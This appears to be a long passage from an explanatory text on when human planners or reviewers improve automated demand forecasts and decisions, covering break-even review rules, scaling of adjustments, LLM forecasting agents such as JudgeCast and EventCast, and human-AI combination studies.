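A firm with several years of records can train a model to predict which decisions a planner will improve, send those to planners and automate the rest. *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning* (Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg, 2025) applies this approach to four years of purchase orders from a large maker of materials handling equipment. It automated about 84% of the software's recommendations and kept three times more of the planners' improvements than automating the same share at random.

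Automating a random 84% of forecasts would keep about 16% of the improvements. If "three times more" means three times as many, the model kept about 48%. Whether losing the rest is worthwhile depends on how many harmful changes the model also prevented and how much time it saved.

Imdahl's *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (2023) gives figures from an earlier version that allow a rough estimate. Planners changed 3.5% of orders and apparently improved about 40% of those, so 10,000 orders would contain 140 good changes and 210 bad ones. The model automated more than 70% of the orders. Planners changed 5.9% of the rest, and 47% of those changes were improvements. If 3,000 orders remained, they would contain about 83 good changes and 94 bad ones. Automation would therefore have removed about 57 good changes and 116 bad ones.

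Once the model stops sending a certain kind of order to planners, the firm can no longer see whether they would have improved it, and the model has less data to learn from when the planners or the market change. Imdahl and colleagues account for this by including the value of learning when they set the cutoff for automation. Their model stayed accurate over time even without data from the automated orders. A simpler safeguard is to send planners a small random sample of the orders that the model would have automated.

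These results come from past records of orders, not from a trial with forecasts. Planners who know the software selected a case for them may feel they ought to change it.

### What a review must save to pay for itself

Each of these rules needs a cutoff, which a break-even calculation can supply. Suppose a planner's time costs €40 an hour and a review takes three minutes, so each review costs €2. The planner reviews 100 forecasts and changes 20. Twelve of the changes save €30 each, and the other eight lose €20 each. The net saving is €360 − €160 = €200, which equals the cost of the 100 reviews, so the firm breaks even.

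Now suppose a filter sends the planner only 30 of those forecasts, including nine of the good changes and four of the bad ones. The changes save €270 − €80 = €190 and the reviews cost €60. The firm is €130 better off, although the filter missed three good changes.

Reviews cover their cost only if the average net saving per change is at least the cost of a review divided by the share of reviews that lead to a change. In the first case that is €2 ÷ 0.2, or €10. If planners change only 3.5% of the forecasts they review, as at the equipment maker, each change has to save €57 on average. Firms whose planners rarely make changes therefore have the most to gain from choosing carefully which forecasts to review.

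Imdahl weighs the same quantities to decide which orders to automate. Let p be the value of an improvement, s the average cost of a review that does not lead to one, and c the cost of the planner's time. A forecast is worth reviewing if the chance that the planner will improve it is greater than:

(s + c) ÷ (p + s)

In the example, the 88 reviews that did not improve the forecast did €160 of damage in total, so s is €160 ÷ 88, or €1.82. The break-even chance is 3.82 ÷ 31.82, or 12%. The planner improved 12 of the 100 forecasts, so the firm broke even.

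Few firms know how much money they save by reducing forecast error, but even a rough comparison with the cost of reviews can be useful. At €40 an hour, the British drug maker's 80 hours of review meetings a month would cost €3,200. According to Goodwin and colleagues, adjustment improved only 51.3% of its forecasts, and half of those improvements were smaller than 0.37%.

### What planners should supply with a change

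*Against Your Better Judgment?* recommends that firms require managers to justify adjustments in writing. An earlier experiment by Goodwin, *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), supports this. Forecasters who had to give a reason made significantly fewer unnecessary changes and were no less likely to make helpful ones. Simply having to answer the question "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" also reduced unnecessary changes, so some of the benefit may come from pausing before making a change, regardless of what the planner writes.

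The pause probably loses its effect once planners have a stock phrase ready, such as "Xmas" at the British retailer. Stock phrases also don't help the firm tell good changes from bad ones.

It is harder to write boilerplate in answer to specific questions. For the cereal promotion used earlier, a planner might have to enter:

- the event, the products and the dates (a supermarket chain will feature the cereal in May)
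- the source (an email from the chain's buyer on 3 April)
- whether the software already includes the event (no)
- the expected effect in units (300 more boxes)
- the comparison behind that figure (the last three promotions added 240, 300 and 360)

A planner who is asked for the effect of an event, instead of a new total, can compare it with the effects of earlier events. If two events fall in the same month, such as a promotion and a price rise, the planner can estimate each effect separately.

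The break-even calculation should also include the time spent filling in the five fields. If a planner spends three extra minutes on each of 20 changes, reviewing 100 forecasts costs €40 more.

### Having a supervisor decide

In some firms a supervisor decides whether to accept a planner's change. The two supervisor experiments mentioned earlier come from *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025).

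In the first, supervisors knew only how often the planner's changes helped overall. They were too optimistic and also showed mean anchoring, a tendency to keep judgments too close to an average. If 40% of changes help, and the helpful ones improve the forecast about as much as the harmful ones worsen it, a supervisor who knows nothing else should choose the AI's forecast every time. Accepting 40% of the changes to match that rate would be a mistake, because the supervisor can't tell which ones will help.

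In the second experiment, the researchers split the success rate by the direction and size of the change. Supervisors might learn, for example, that 75% of large cuts help but only 35% of small increases. At a given level of detail, whether the percentages were close together or far apart made no significant difference. But when they were far apart, supervisors used the guidance more when it was more detailed. A firm that wants supervisors to use its records should therefore show them a separate success rate for each kind of change, especially where the rates differ widely.

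But if the rates differ that much, the firm could write the rule into the software and save the supervisor's time. A supervisor helps only by knowing something beyond the success rate, for example that the chain has cancelled the promotion.

### Averaging and scaling the changes

A firm can accept part of a manager's change instead of all or none of it. Blattberg and Hoch proposed in 1990 that firms give equal weight to the model's forecast and the manager's. If the model forecasts 1,000 and the manager raises it to 1,400, the average is 1,200, so averaging halves the manager's change.

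A half is right only if planners tend to change forecasts by twice as much as they should. A firm can work out the best fraction from its records. As before, let a be the adjustment and e actual demand minus the system forecast. If the firm uses a fraction k of each change, the squared error left over is (e − k × a)². Added up over many cases, this is smallest when:

k = sum of (a × e) ÷ sum of a²

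This is the same ratio that has to exceed one-half for the full changes to reduce squared error. Ten invented adjustments show how it works:

| Product | Change (a) | Demand minus system forecast (e) | a × e | a² | Miss with full change | Miss with 48% of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 | +60 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 12 |
| B | +40 | +30 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 10 | 11 |
| C | +80 | −20 | −1,600 | 6,400 | 100 | 58 |
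| D | +60 | +50 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 10 | 21 |
| E | +20 | +10 | 200 | 400 | 10 | 0 |
| F | +100 | +40 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 60 | 8 |
| G | −50 | −50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 26 |
| H | −30 | −20 | 600 | 900 | 10 | 6 |
| I | −40 | −50 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 10 | 31 |
| J | −10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **17,900** | **37,100** | **260** | **178** |

The best single factor to apply to every change is 17,900 ÷ 37,100, or 0.48. The system forecasts missed by 330 units in total. Applying the changes in full reduces the total miss to 260 units, and applying 48% of each change reduces it to 178.

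But the single factor spoils the cuts, which were about the right size to begin with. Calculated separately, the factor is 0.4 for the six increases and 1 for the four cuts. The table below compares these options, along with simple averaging and a correction that subtracts the usual error:

| What the firm does with the changes | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 33.0 | 1,450 |
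| Accepts them in full | 26.0 | 1,580 |
| Averages the two forecasts | 17.5 | 588 |
| Uses 48% of every change | 17.8 | 586 |
| Uses 40% of increases and all of each cut | 14.4 | 428 |
| Accepts them, then subtracts the usual error | 20.0 | 696 |

Averaging did almost as well here as the best single factor. It gives a lower squared error than either ignoring the changes or accepting them in full whenever the best factor lies between ¼ and ¾, so it is a reasonable choice for a firm with too few records to estimate that factor. Based on the factors Fildes and colleagues reported for the British manufacturers, about 0.45 for increases and 0.99 for cuts, it seems best to average the increases and accept the cuts. For the retailer, with factors of 0.27 and 0.62, it seems best to average the cuts and use only about a quarter of each increase.

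### Correcting the usual bias

For the last row of the table, the firm subtracts the average error of past adjusted forecasts from new ones. The six increases left the forecasts 38 units too high on average, so it takes 38 units off each. This helps less than scaling because the planner's errors grew with the size of the change. It would even turn the 20-unit increase for product E into an 18-unit cut. Subtracting a fixed amount better suits planners who add the same reserve to every forecast.

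In their pooled analysis, Fildes and colleagues found that correcting adjusted forecasts for bias improved them. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, describes similar evidence from Brau and colleagues, who studied a method in which a person adjusts the forecast and software then detects and corrects the bias in the adjustments. This method did better than ordinary adjustment and other ways of combining people with software in the laboratory, and in most cases in the field.

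A correction that works on past data can fail on new data. *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (2025) tested corrections on professional forecasters' predictions of US corporate profits as a share of GDP. The bias was clear in the past data, but it changed over time, which made new forecasts hard to improve. Planners' habits may be steadier than the economy, but a new sales director or promotions policy could change them.

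With only ten adjustments, a single one can change the estimate considerably. Without product C, where demand moved in the opposite direction to the adjustment, the best factor would be 0.64 instead of 0.48. A firm should therefore estimate the factor on older adjustments, test it on newer ones and recalculate it regularly.

Scaling can encourage planners to exaggerate their changes, and recalculating the factor corrects for some of this. A planner who learns that the software halves every change may start to double them. If every change doubles, a × e doubles and a² quadruples, so the new factor is half the old one and the final forecast stays the same. If only some planners exaggerate, a shared factor would shrink the other planners' changes too much, so the firm would need a factor for each planner.

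The factor should also depend on the reason for the change. If a planner adds 400 boxes for a signed order, the software should not cut that to 192 because other people's guesses were too large. If the firm has recorded the reason for each change, it can calculate separate factors for signed orders and rumours. The factor for signed orders will probably be close to 1, and the one for rumours may be close to zero.

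## Whether software can make event adjustments itself

The rules for choosing and scaling adjustments all assume that a person makes the change, because a person may know about an event that the forecasting system has missed. Forecasting systems missed some of this information only because older software could not read text. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a promotion calendar, a news story or a planner's note. If they can also turn what they read into an adjustment of about the right size, a firm needs fewer people to change forecasts.

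### An agent that adjusts an airline forecast

Researchers at the travel company Trip.com describe such a system in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, published in June 2026. It is an agent, meaning a language model that can run other programs. Its handling of New Year 2026 on a popular Chinese air route shows the steps:

1. A general-purpose forecasting model, TimesFM, makes the system forecast from past sales alone. For 1 January it gives 1,012.5 tickets. (Trip.com rescaled the data, so these are not real ticket counts.)
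2. The agent checks a calendar, which lists 1 and 2 January as holidays.
3. It looks up sales a year earlier. They were 807.6 on 1 January 2025, a holiday, and 1,336.5 on 2 January, a working day, a ratio of 0.60.
4. It checks whether the system forecast already includes a holiday drop, and it doesn't.
5. It records the event, the dates, the change, the evidence and a confidence score, here 0.7.
6. It multiplies the forecast by 0.60, which gives 607.5 for 1 January.

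Once sales are known, the agent compares both forecasts with them and stores a lesson for later. The software locks past sales and the system forecast, so the firm can always calculate forecast value added. It rejects changes for dates outside the forecast period. It does not limit the size of a change, although large increases harmed forecasts most in the supply-chain studies.

The researchers tested the agent on 126 days of past data ending on 5 May 2026. They compared it with the unadjusted system forecast and with Prophet, an older forecasting program that they supplied with holiday information. The table shows average absolute errors. The row for other days was calculated from the published figures.

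| Period | System forecast | Prophet | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year | 304 | 241 | 28 |
| Spring Festival | 743 | 509 | 89 |
| Qingming Festival | 324 | 199 | 169 |
| Labour Day | 516 | 188 | 59 |
| Other days | 204 | 153 | 205 |
| All 126 days | 260 | 183 | 186 |

The agent removed most of the error on three of the four holidays and left ordinary days almost unchanged, as a good planner would. But Prophet was more accurate on ordinary days, so the two were about equally accurate overall.

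This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers one route, and all six event adjustments the researchers list lowered the forecast, the direction in which people also do best. For Spring Festival, the agent mostly copied the previous year's sales for the matching holiday dates, so a simple rule might have worked nearly as well. In these tests the agent used a calendar and past sales, not news, and the researchers did not compare it with an airline analyst.

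They also tested the stored lessons on ordinary weeks. The agent's error was slightly higher with the lessons than without them in one week (176 against 172) and much lower in the next (60 against 93). The lessons were that sales had recently exceeded the system forecast by 2.5% and then by 18%. Planners tend to carry recent errors forward in this way, which hurts their forecasts when demand is steady. Two weeks are too few to show whether it helps the agent.

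### JudgeCast and its mistakes

*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, September 2026) splits an adjustment into two decisions, one about the direction of each influence and one about the size of the total change. A forecasting model first makes a system forecast from past values alone. A language model then labels the expected effect of each listed influence, such as a promotion or the weather, on a five-point scale from strongly downward to strongly upward. It then turns the labels into a number, using similar past cases as a guide.

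JudgeCast learns from each outcome, but the cause of a forecast error isn't clear from the error alone. If sales beat the forecast during a promotion in a rainy week, the promotion may have been stronger than expected, the rain may have mattered less, or the rain may have changed how customers responded to the promotion. JudgeCast therefore generates four alternative sets of labels, works out the adjustment each would have led to, and compares these adjustments and the original one with the actual error. It stores the best one only if it beats making no change. Kwon and colleagues warn that the best-performing labels may still not be the true explanation.

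JudgeCast had the lowest error on all seven datasets in the test, which were five sets of electricity prices, Austrian electricity demand, and daily sales at ten stores of the German drugstore chain Rossmann. For the Rossmann stores, the average absolute error fell 9%, from 1,311 to 1,197.

Learning from outcomes was essential for the Rossmann stores. In one variant, the system stored its original decisions whenever they improved a forecast, without considering alternatives. The error rose to 1,632, 24% higher than with no adjustments. A planner who remembers only the promotions that went well could make the same mistake, since an adjustment can succeed for the wrong reason.

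Kwon and colleagues also examined JudgeCast's failures on prices from PJM, an American electricity market, and found three main kinds:

- **Wrong direction.** The adjustment moved the forecast away from the actual price. This was more likely when the influences were only slightly unusual and similar past cases disagreed.
- **Needless adjustment.** The system forecast was already close, and the change made it worse.
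- **Missed reversal.** The forecast needed raising for some hours and lowering for others, but the adjustment went mostly one way.

Planners also make the first two errors, though the causes may differ. Optimism and pressure from colleagues seem to explain some of the planners' errors, whereas JudgeCast usually followed past cases that supported the change. Better reasoning would not have prevented many of these failures, because nothing known at the time suggested the change was wrong. Making smaller changes when past cases disagree might limit the damage. The researchers don't say how often each failure occurred.

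JudgeCast reads a table of influences, not news or notes, and much of that information could go into the forecasting model directly. When Kwon and colleagues tried this on Nordic and German electricity prices, the forecasting model alone beat JudgeCast, and in the German case its squared error was less than half of JudgeCast's. JudgeCast did better when one influence was out of step by 12 hours, and on three other datasets where the extra information made the forecasting model worse. One of these was Walmart's sales, where JudgeCast cut the average error by less than 1%. If a firm has clean event data and a model that can use it, adding the data to the model is therefore the first thing to try.

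### Knowing when to leave a forecast alone

Software, like people, can make a forecast worse by adjusting it needlessly. *ReasonCast* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Alibaba's daily sales data. In two weeks with no major event, the system forecast's total absolute error was 7.9% of total sales. When the researchers forced the software to take event descriptions into account, the error rose to 9.6%.

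The system can skip the event step when it seems unnecessary. It did so in those two weeks, so the error stayed at 7.9%. In the product categories that holidays affect most, its error on holidays was 39.1%, compared with 42.4% for the best rival software. Even after training, event text made the forecast worse in about 15% of cases.

Software can also miss a change that it should make. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Amazon showed language models charts of past sales and forecasts, with some of the forecasts deliberately made wrong, and asked whether each forecast was reasonable. The best model scored 0.88, where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms, and the one human expert tested scored 0.97. All the models did worst when a forecast left out a coming promotion even though earlier promotions had raised sales. The models date from early to mid-2025,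 so current ones may do better.

### People against language models

The best-known direct comparison is now mostly of historical interest. *Humans vs. large language models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2025), published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, compared 123 business graduate students with five models tested in August 2023: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5, Bard, Bing and Llama 2. The students had taken a forecasting course and had about a year and a half of business experience on average.

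Everyone forecast the next period's sales for the same 24 products from an Australian food manufacturer. They saw past sales, a statistical forecast, whether a promotion was planned, and whether competitors' activity was likely to raise or lower sales. The models received the same information as text and tables.

No model forecast significantly better than the students. After allowing for sales volume, ChatGPT-3.5's average percentage error was 15 points higher than theirs and Llama 2's was 9 points higher. The other three models' errors did not differ significantly from the students'. ChatGPT-4's was closest, at 0.7 points higher, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points lower to 6 points higher. Promotions raised the students' error by about 3 points and ChatGPT-3.5's by about 30.

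The experiment provides little evidence about whether software or planners would make better adjustments today. The models are several generations old, and the participants were students rather than working planners. The models also had almost no text to interpret, because Abolghasemi and colleagues had reduced each event to a yes or no, or a positive or negative.

*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model, on repeatedly deciding how much stock to order before knowing demand. The models overreacted to the latest demand figure even more than people do.

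By late 2025, AI had caught up with expert human forecasters at predicting world events, which requires reading and weighing news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches news sources and matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a standard set of questions. Predicting whether a law will pass is different from predicting how many boxes a promotion will sell, but the result makes it hard to argue that software can't interpret news.

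In a stock-ordering experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people could still improve on a language model's recommended orders by changing them. They often did so just after demand jumped, or when an earlier order had gone missing and the model had not detected it. For a blazer, they ordered less than the model in summer and more as autumn approached. None of this required private information, so people may sometimes add value by interpreting the same facts better. This advantage will probably shrink as models improve.

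### What only a person can know

People have a more lasting advantage over software when they know something that nobody has recorded. For example, a supermarket chain might plan to feature a cereal in May. The promotion is in the supplier's calendar, so software can add the usual 300 boxes to the forecast. If the chain's buyer then phones the account manager to move the promotion to June, the software will keep adding the boxes to May until the account manager records the change.

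| Information | Can software read it? | What a person can add |
|---|---|---|
| Public holidays and weather forecasts | Yes | Very little |
| The firm's planned promotions and prices | Yes, if staff keep the records up to date | Corrections to the records |
| A strike or a fire at a competitor | Yes, once somebody reports it | Earlier news from customers or suppliers |
| A customer's phone call | Only after somebody records it | The news itself |
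| Whether a buyer's promises can be trusted | Only if the firm has kept past promises and their results | Judgement about a new or unusual case |

Some of the outside information in earlier studies now belongs in the top half of the table. For example, planners at the European retailer with machine-learning forecasts did better when they knew about local events or competitors' actions, which often appear in public sources. But the car-parts merchants learned from conversations with suppliers which new parts were failing, and software can't search those conversations if nobody recorded them.

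False event descriptions can mislead the software. When Yang and colleagues reversed the meaning of the descriptions in their system, so that an expected rise became a fall, the error increased in 13 of 15 test weeks, by as much as 25 percentage points. A sales manager who exaggerates a promotion in the notes could therefore mislead the software as easily as they could mislead a planner. The Trip.com agent has some protection against this because its instructions rank a user's word below evidence from past sales. A change based only on what a user says gets a confidence score of 0.3, the lowest level. But the same rule would also give low confidence to an account manager's correct report of the phone call.

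### Tests inside working firms

Some firms already use language models in live forecasting, but they don't use the two systems that adjust forecasts most like a planner would. Trip.com's researchers and Kwon and colleagues tested those systems only on past data, and Yang and colleagues did the same with theirs at Alibaba.

The strongest case of live use is at ByteDance, where the system described in *EventCast* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has run on a large e-commerce platform in four countries since March 2025. Staff already keep records of campaigns, holidays and seller incentives. A language model summarises what those records imply for each date, and a separate forecasting model combines the summary with past demand. Warehouse managers use the forecasts to plan staffing up to four days ahead.

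During events, the system's average absolute error was 45% lower than that of the best rival software, even though the rivals had the same event summaries. Removing the event information more than doubled its error one day ahead and increased it almost sixfold four days ahead. The system still needs people, but they record events instead of changing forecasts. This approach is a larger version of the promotion marker that beat the planners at the household products manufacturer.

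Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR*, went further with a live controlled trial at Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, 1688. Their software predicts what a merchant will sell under different advertising budgets, then corrects the prediction using news and holidays. They report gains in budget planning, which is different from adjusting a demand forecast. Microsoft uses a language model more cautiously, according to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025). The model compares successive versions of the company's demand plan for servers, emails an explanation of what changed and points out possible errors for planners to review. This used to take planners several days, with help from other departments.

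None of these firms has reported a trial that gave some products to a language model and others to its own planners. EventCast was compared only with other programs, so its results don't measure what planners would have added. It also forecasts at most four days ahead, because the platform settles many promotion details only shortly beforehand. A manufacturer that orders months ahead has to act before such details are recorded anywhere, when a salesperson's conversation with the customer may be the only source.

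## When human review adds value to automated decisions

A salesperson who has just spoken to a customer can improve a forecast, and a loan officer who knows why an applicant missed a payment might improve a credit decision for much the same reason. Both are reviewers, people who can change what a system proposes before it takes effect. The forecasting studies suggest an argument about when a firm should want one:

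1. The reviewer knows something relevant that the system does not.
2. The reviewer can tell which cases that knowledge applies to.
3. The reviewer finds out whether earlier changes helped.
4. The reviewer can act before the decision takes effect.
5. Therefore, decisions will be better with the reviewer than without.

### Knowing more than the system

People can improve automated decisions without outside knowledge, and having it doesn't guarantee an improvement. The airline analysts who inflated their forecasts had no special knowledge of individual flights, but simulations suggest they earned the airline money by making up for a poor optimizer. Planners at the household products manufacturer knew about real promotions that the software had missed, but they still made the forecasts for those weeks worse.

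What matters more is whether reviewers can pick out the cases where they are right and the system is wrong. Suppose a system makes the right decision in 85 cases out of 100. A reviewer who catches a third of its errors corrects five of the 15. If the same reviewer also overturns one in ten of the right decisions, that spoils 8.5 of them, and accuracy falls from 85% to 81.5%. If A is the system's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and s the share of its right decisions that the reviewer spoils, review raises accuracy only if:

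r × (1 − A) > s × A

If a system is 85% accurate, human review improves its accuracy only when the share of its errors that reviewers correct (r) is more than 5.7 times the share of its correct decisions that they make wrong (s). At 95% accuracy, r has to be more than 19 times s, so reviewers have to become more selective as the system improves. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives general conditions for a person and an AI together to outperform either one alone, and these also depend on the two correcting each other's errors.

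Experts can find it hard to judge when an automated system is wrong. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked events in sleep recordings and could revise their marks after seeing an AI's suggestions. The suggestions led them to miss fewer events but add more false ones, and on average they could not reliably tell the AI's correct marks from its mistakes. Better presentation may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the work of AI agents missed small errors with large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

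A system can make human review easier by indicating when it is likely to be wrong. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people received advice from AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence matched their correctness. People gained more from the AIs whose confidence matched better. A forecasting system that marked its least certain forecasts might help planners in the same way, if the marks were reliable.

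### Feedback and time

A planner who hears that a customer has cancelled an order can correct this month's forecast without seeing the sales figures. Both the planner and the firm need feedback to learn whether such changes usually help.

Feedback can also mislead staff. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* attributes store staff ordering less than the software proposes after a product has sold out to censored demand, which is demand that sales figures miss once stock runs out. Suppose a shop stocks 20 loaves and sells them all by noon, but could have sold 35. The staff see sales of 20, decide that the software's proposal of 35 is too high, order 25 and run out again.

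The fashion retailer Zara used software to recommend prices for clearance sales, but managers often ignored it because they were watching how fast the stock was selling instead of how much revenue it brought in. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that displaying the revenue measure had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. When Zara added a reference point that showed whether the revenue figure was good or bad, managers in franchise countries followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, from a baseline of 46.4%.

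Reviewers need enough time to investigate a forecast, as well as a deadline they can meet. At the British retailer, four people handled more than 26,000 forecasts a week. If they had looked at them all in a 40-hour week, they would have had about 22 seconds for each one, which is long enough to notice a strange number but not to phone a supplier about it.

### People and AI in other tasks

The largest body of evidence outside forecasting is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

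People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text, there was a gain of 0.19, but it was not statistically significant.

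The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI alone beat people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

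Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, so someone who couldn't tell when to trust the AI could override good advice.

These experiments don't represent planners who have news from a customer well. Someone judging whether a hotel review is fake reads the same text as the AI and probably knows nothing else about it. The meta-analysis is therefore closer to a test of planners without outside information, and its result agrees with what the forecasting studies found for those planners. It also covers mostly older AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and her co-authors looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

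Newer evidence suggests that the loss persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier sample. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the person added anything. AI agents found and coded the studies, with only small checks by the researchers, so some entries are probably wrong.

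Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison is exploratory, but it fits the car-parts experiments. In those, merchants lowered profit when they overruled stocking decisions and raised it when they changed the forecasts behind them.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Even a reviewer who could catch the system's errors may stop looking for them. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this as a choice about effort. If a correct decision is worth €10 to a reviewer and a careful check takes effort they value at €1, they will check only when the chance of an error is above 10%. As the AI improves, the chance of an error falls below 10% in more cases, and the reviewer lets the errors in those cases through.

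To test the idea, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters an AI that was 75% accurate, one that was 85% accurate, one that was almost always right, or none, and told them how accurate it was. They practised on the first 12 applications. The table gives the results for the other 32, calculated by adding the estimated effect of each AI to the average without one:

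| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about a third less time on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI. They spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI may have made people more careful, rather than the better one making them careless.

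The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The one-point gap between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The group with the weaker AI did better on a second measure, which also took the recruiters' confidence into account, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the recruiters read descriptions of the two AIs that differed by only a few words and one number.

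Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. The recruiters were right 74% of the time, so for every 100 applications they overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Paying more attention would have helped only if it had made them better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. Dell'Acqua's experiment is good evidence that people spend less time checking a better system, but weak evidence that a firm should therefore choose a worse one.

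### Rare failures and sudden shocks

Nearly all of this evidence measures average accuracy in ordinary periods, but the main reason for having a reviewer may be to prevent rare, large losses. Suppose review costs a firm €20,000 a year in time and spoiled forecasts but prevents a €1 million loss about once in 20 years. It then saves an average of €50,000 a year, so the firm should keep it. But a two-year study would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case, and without one the researchers would conclude that review loses money.

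Zillow, an American property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars after it reduced human review of its automated offers on houses. In 2018 it began using software to make the offers, then repaired and resold the houses it bought. At first, local estate agents also priced each house, and a team at headquarters vetted the offers. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Zillow then cut back both checks to make offers faster. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought almost 10,000 homes. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing the business, writing down the value of its homes by $304 million and expecting a further loss of $240 million to $265 million.

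This case seems to support human review, but people may also have caused much of the loss. That spring the software had underestimated how fast prices were rising, and its offers were too low to win enough houses. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Zillow responded by "turning up the dials" on its offers, just as the rival firm Redfin was becoming more cautious. If so, the costly step was a large increase in thousands of offers at once. Fortune (2022) puts more of the blame on the software, which struggled to predict prices in an overheated market. Under either account, the agents and headquarters staff might have caught the overpayment, but nobody can know because Zillow had reduced their role.

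During the COVID-19 pandemic, past sales stopped being a guide to demand. Conventional revenue management needs long and stable booking records, as *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) notes, but the records available in spring 2020 came from before most people stopped flying. Air Canada was also trying out new forecasts when the pandemic struck, and *Assessing the Impact* (2021) reports that the upheaval in flights and revenue made it impossible to tell whether they had helped. This supports the complaint that studies tend to leave out the periods that matter most.

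People intervened more. The Verge reported that Walmart's ordering program was changing its recommendations more often and that a manager was checking them more often. A study by the University of Warwick and the software firm Blue Yonder, summarised in Blue Yonder's *New study provides insights into how retailers have responded to COVID-19*, stressed that people needed to intervene because existing processes couldn't keep up.

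But research comparing people with software in a crisis mostly favours the software. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* describes work by three Alibaba researchers and an academic, who found that AI can outperform human buyers during deep disruption, partly because people overreact to risk. Alibaba has an interest in that result. *Algorithm Aversion During Disruptions* simulated decisions about reserve stock using a retailer's data, and found that managers rejected the algorithm during supply disruptions even though its decisions were significantly better than theirs. KLM's experts made their largest overestimates in the 2008 downturn. The strongest evidence in favour of human review is the field experiment at the consumer goods company, where people improved long-range forecasts for established products, but not for new ones, in April 2020.

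Ordinary averages can't measure the value of review in a crisis, but that value isn't necessarily high. Reviewers may be poorly prepared to help when a rare failure comes. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous and a reviewer checks 100 a day, the reviewer will see a disaster about twice a year, after thousands of decisions that needed no change. Few people would stay alert, and Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters suggests that they would become less careful as the system improved. They would also get little practice at correcting the system.

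A simple rule can catch many of the same failures. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing software that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million, and another error that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A maximum and minimum price would have stopped both without anyone watching. Zillow could have capped the number of homes it bought each week, or required approval to continue once it was listing many of them for less than it had paid. Such limits need to apply to people's changes as well as the software's, since someone "turning up the dials" could otherwise bypass them.

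Limits and alarms catch only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, and a person still has to work out what happened after an alarm. A sensible compromise is to call reviewers in when an alarm sounds and keep them in practice the rest of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong. A firm that mixes such cases into ordinary work can also count how many of the planted errors its reviewers catch (r in the earlier formula) and how many sound decisions they overturn (s).

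### Review for accountability

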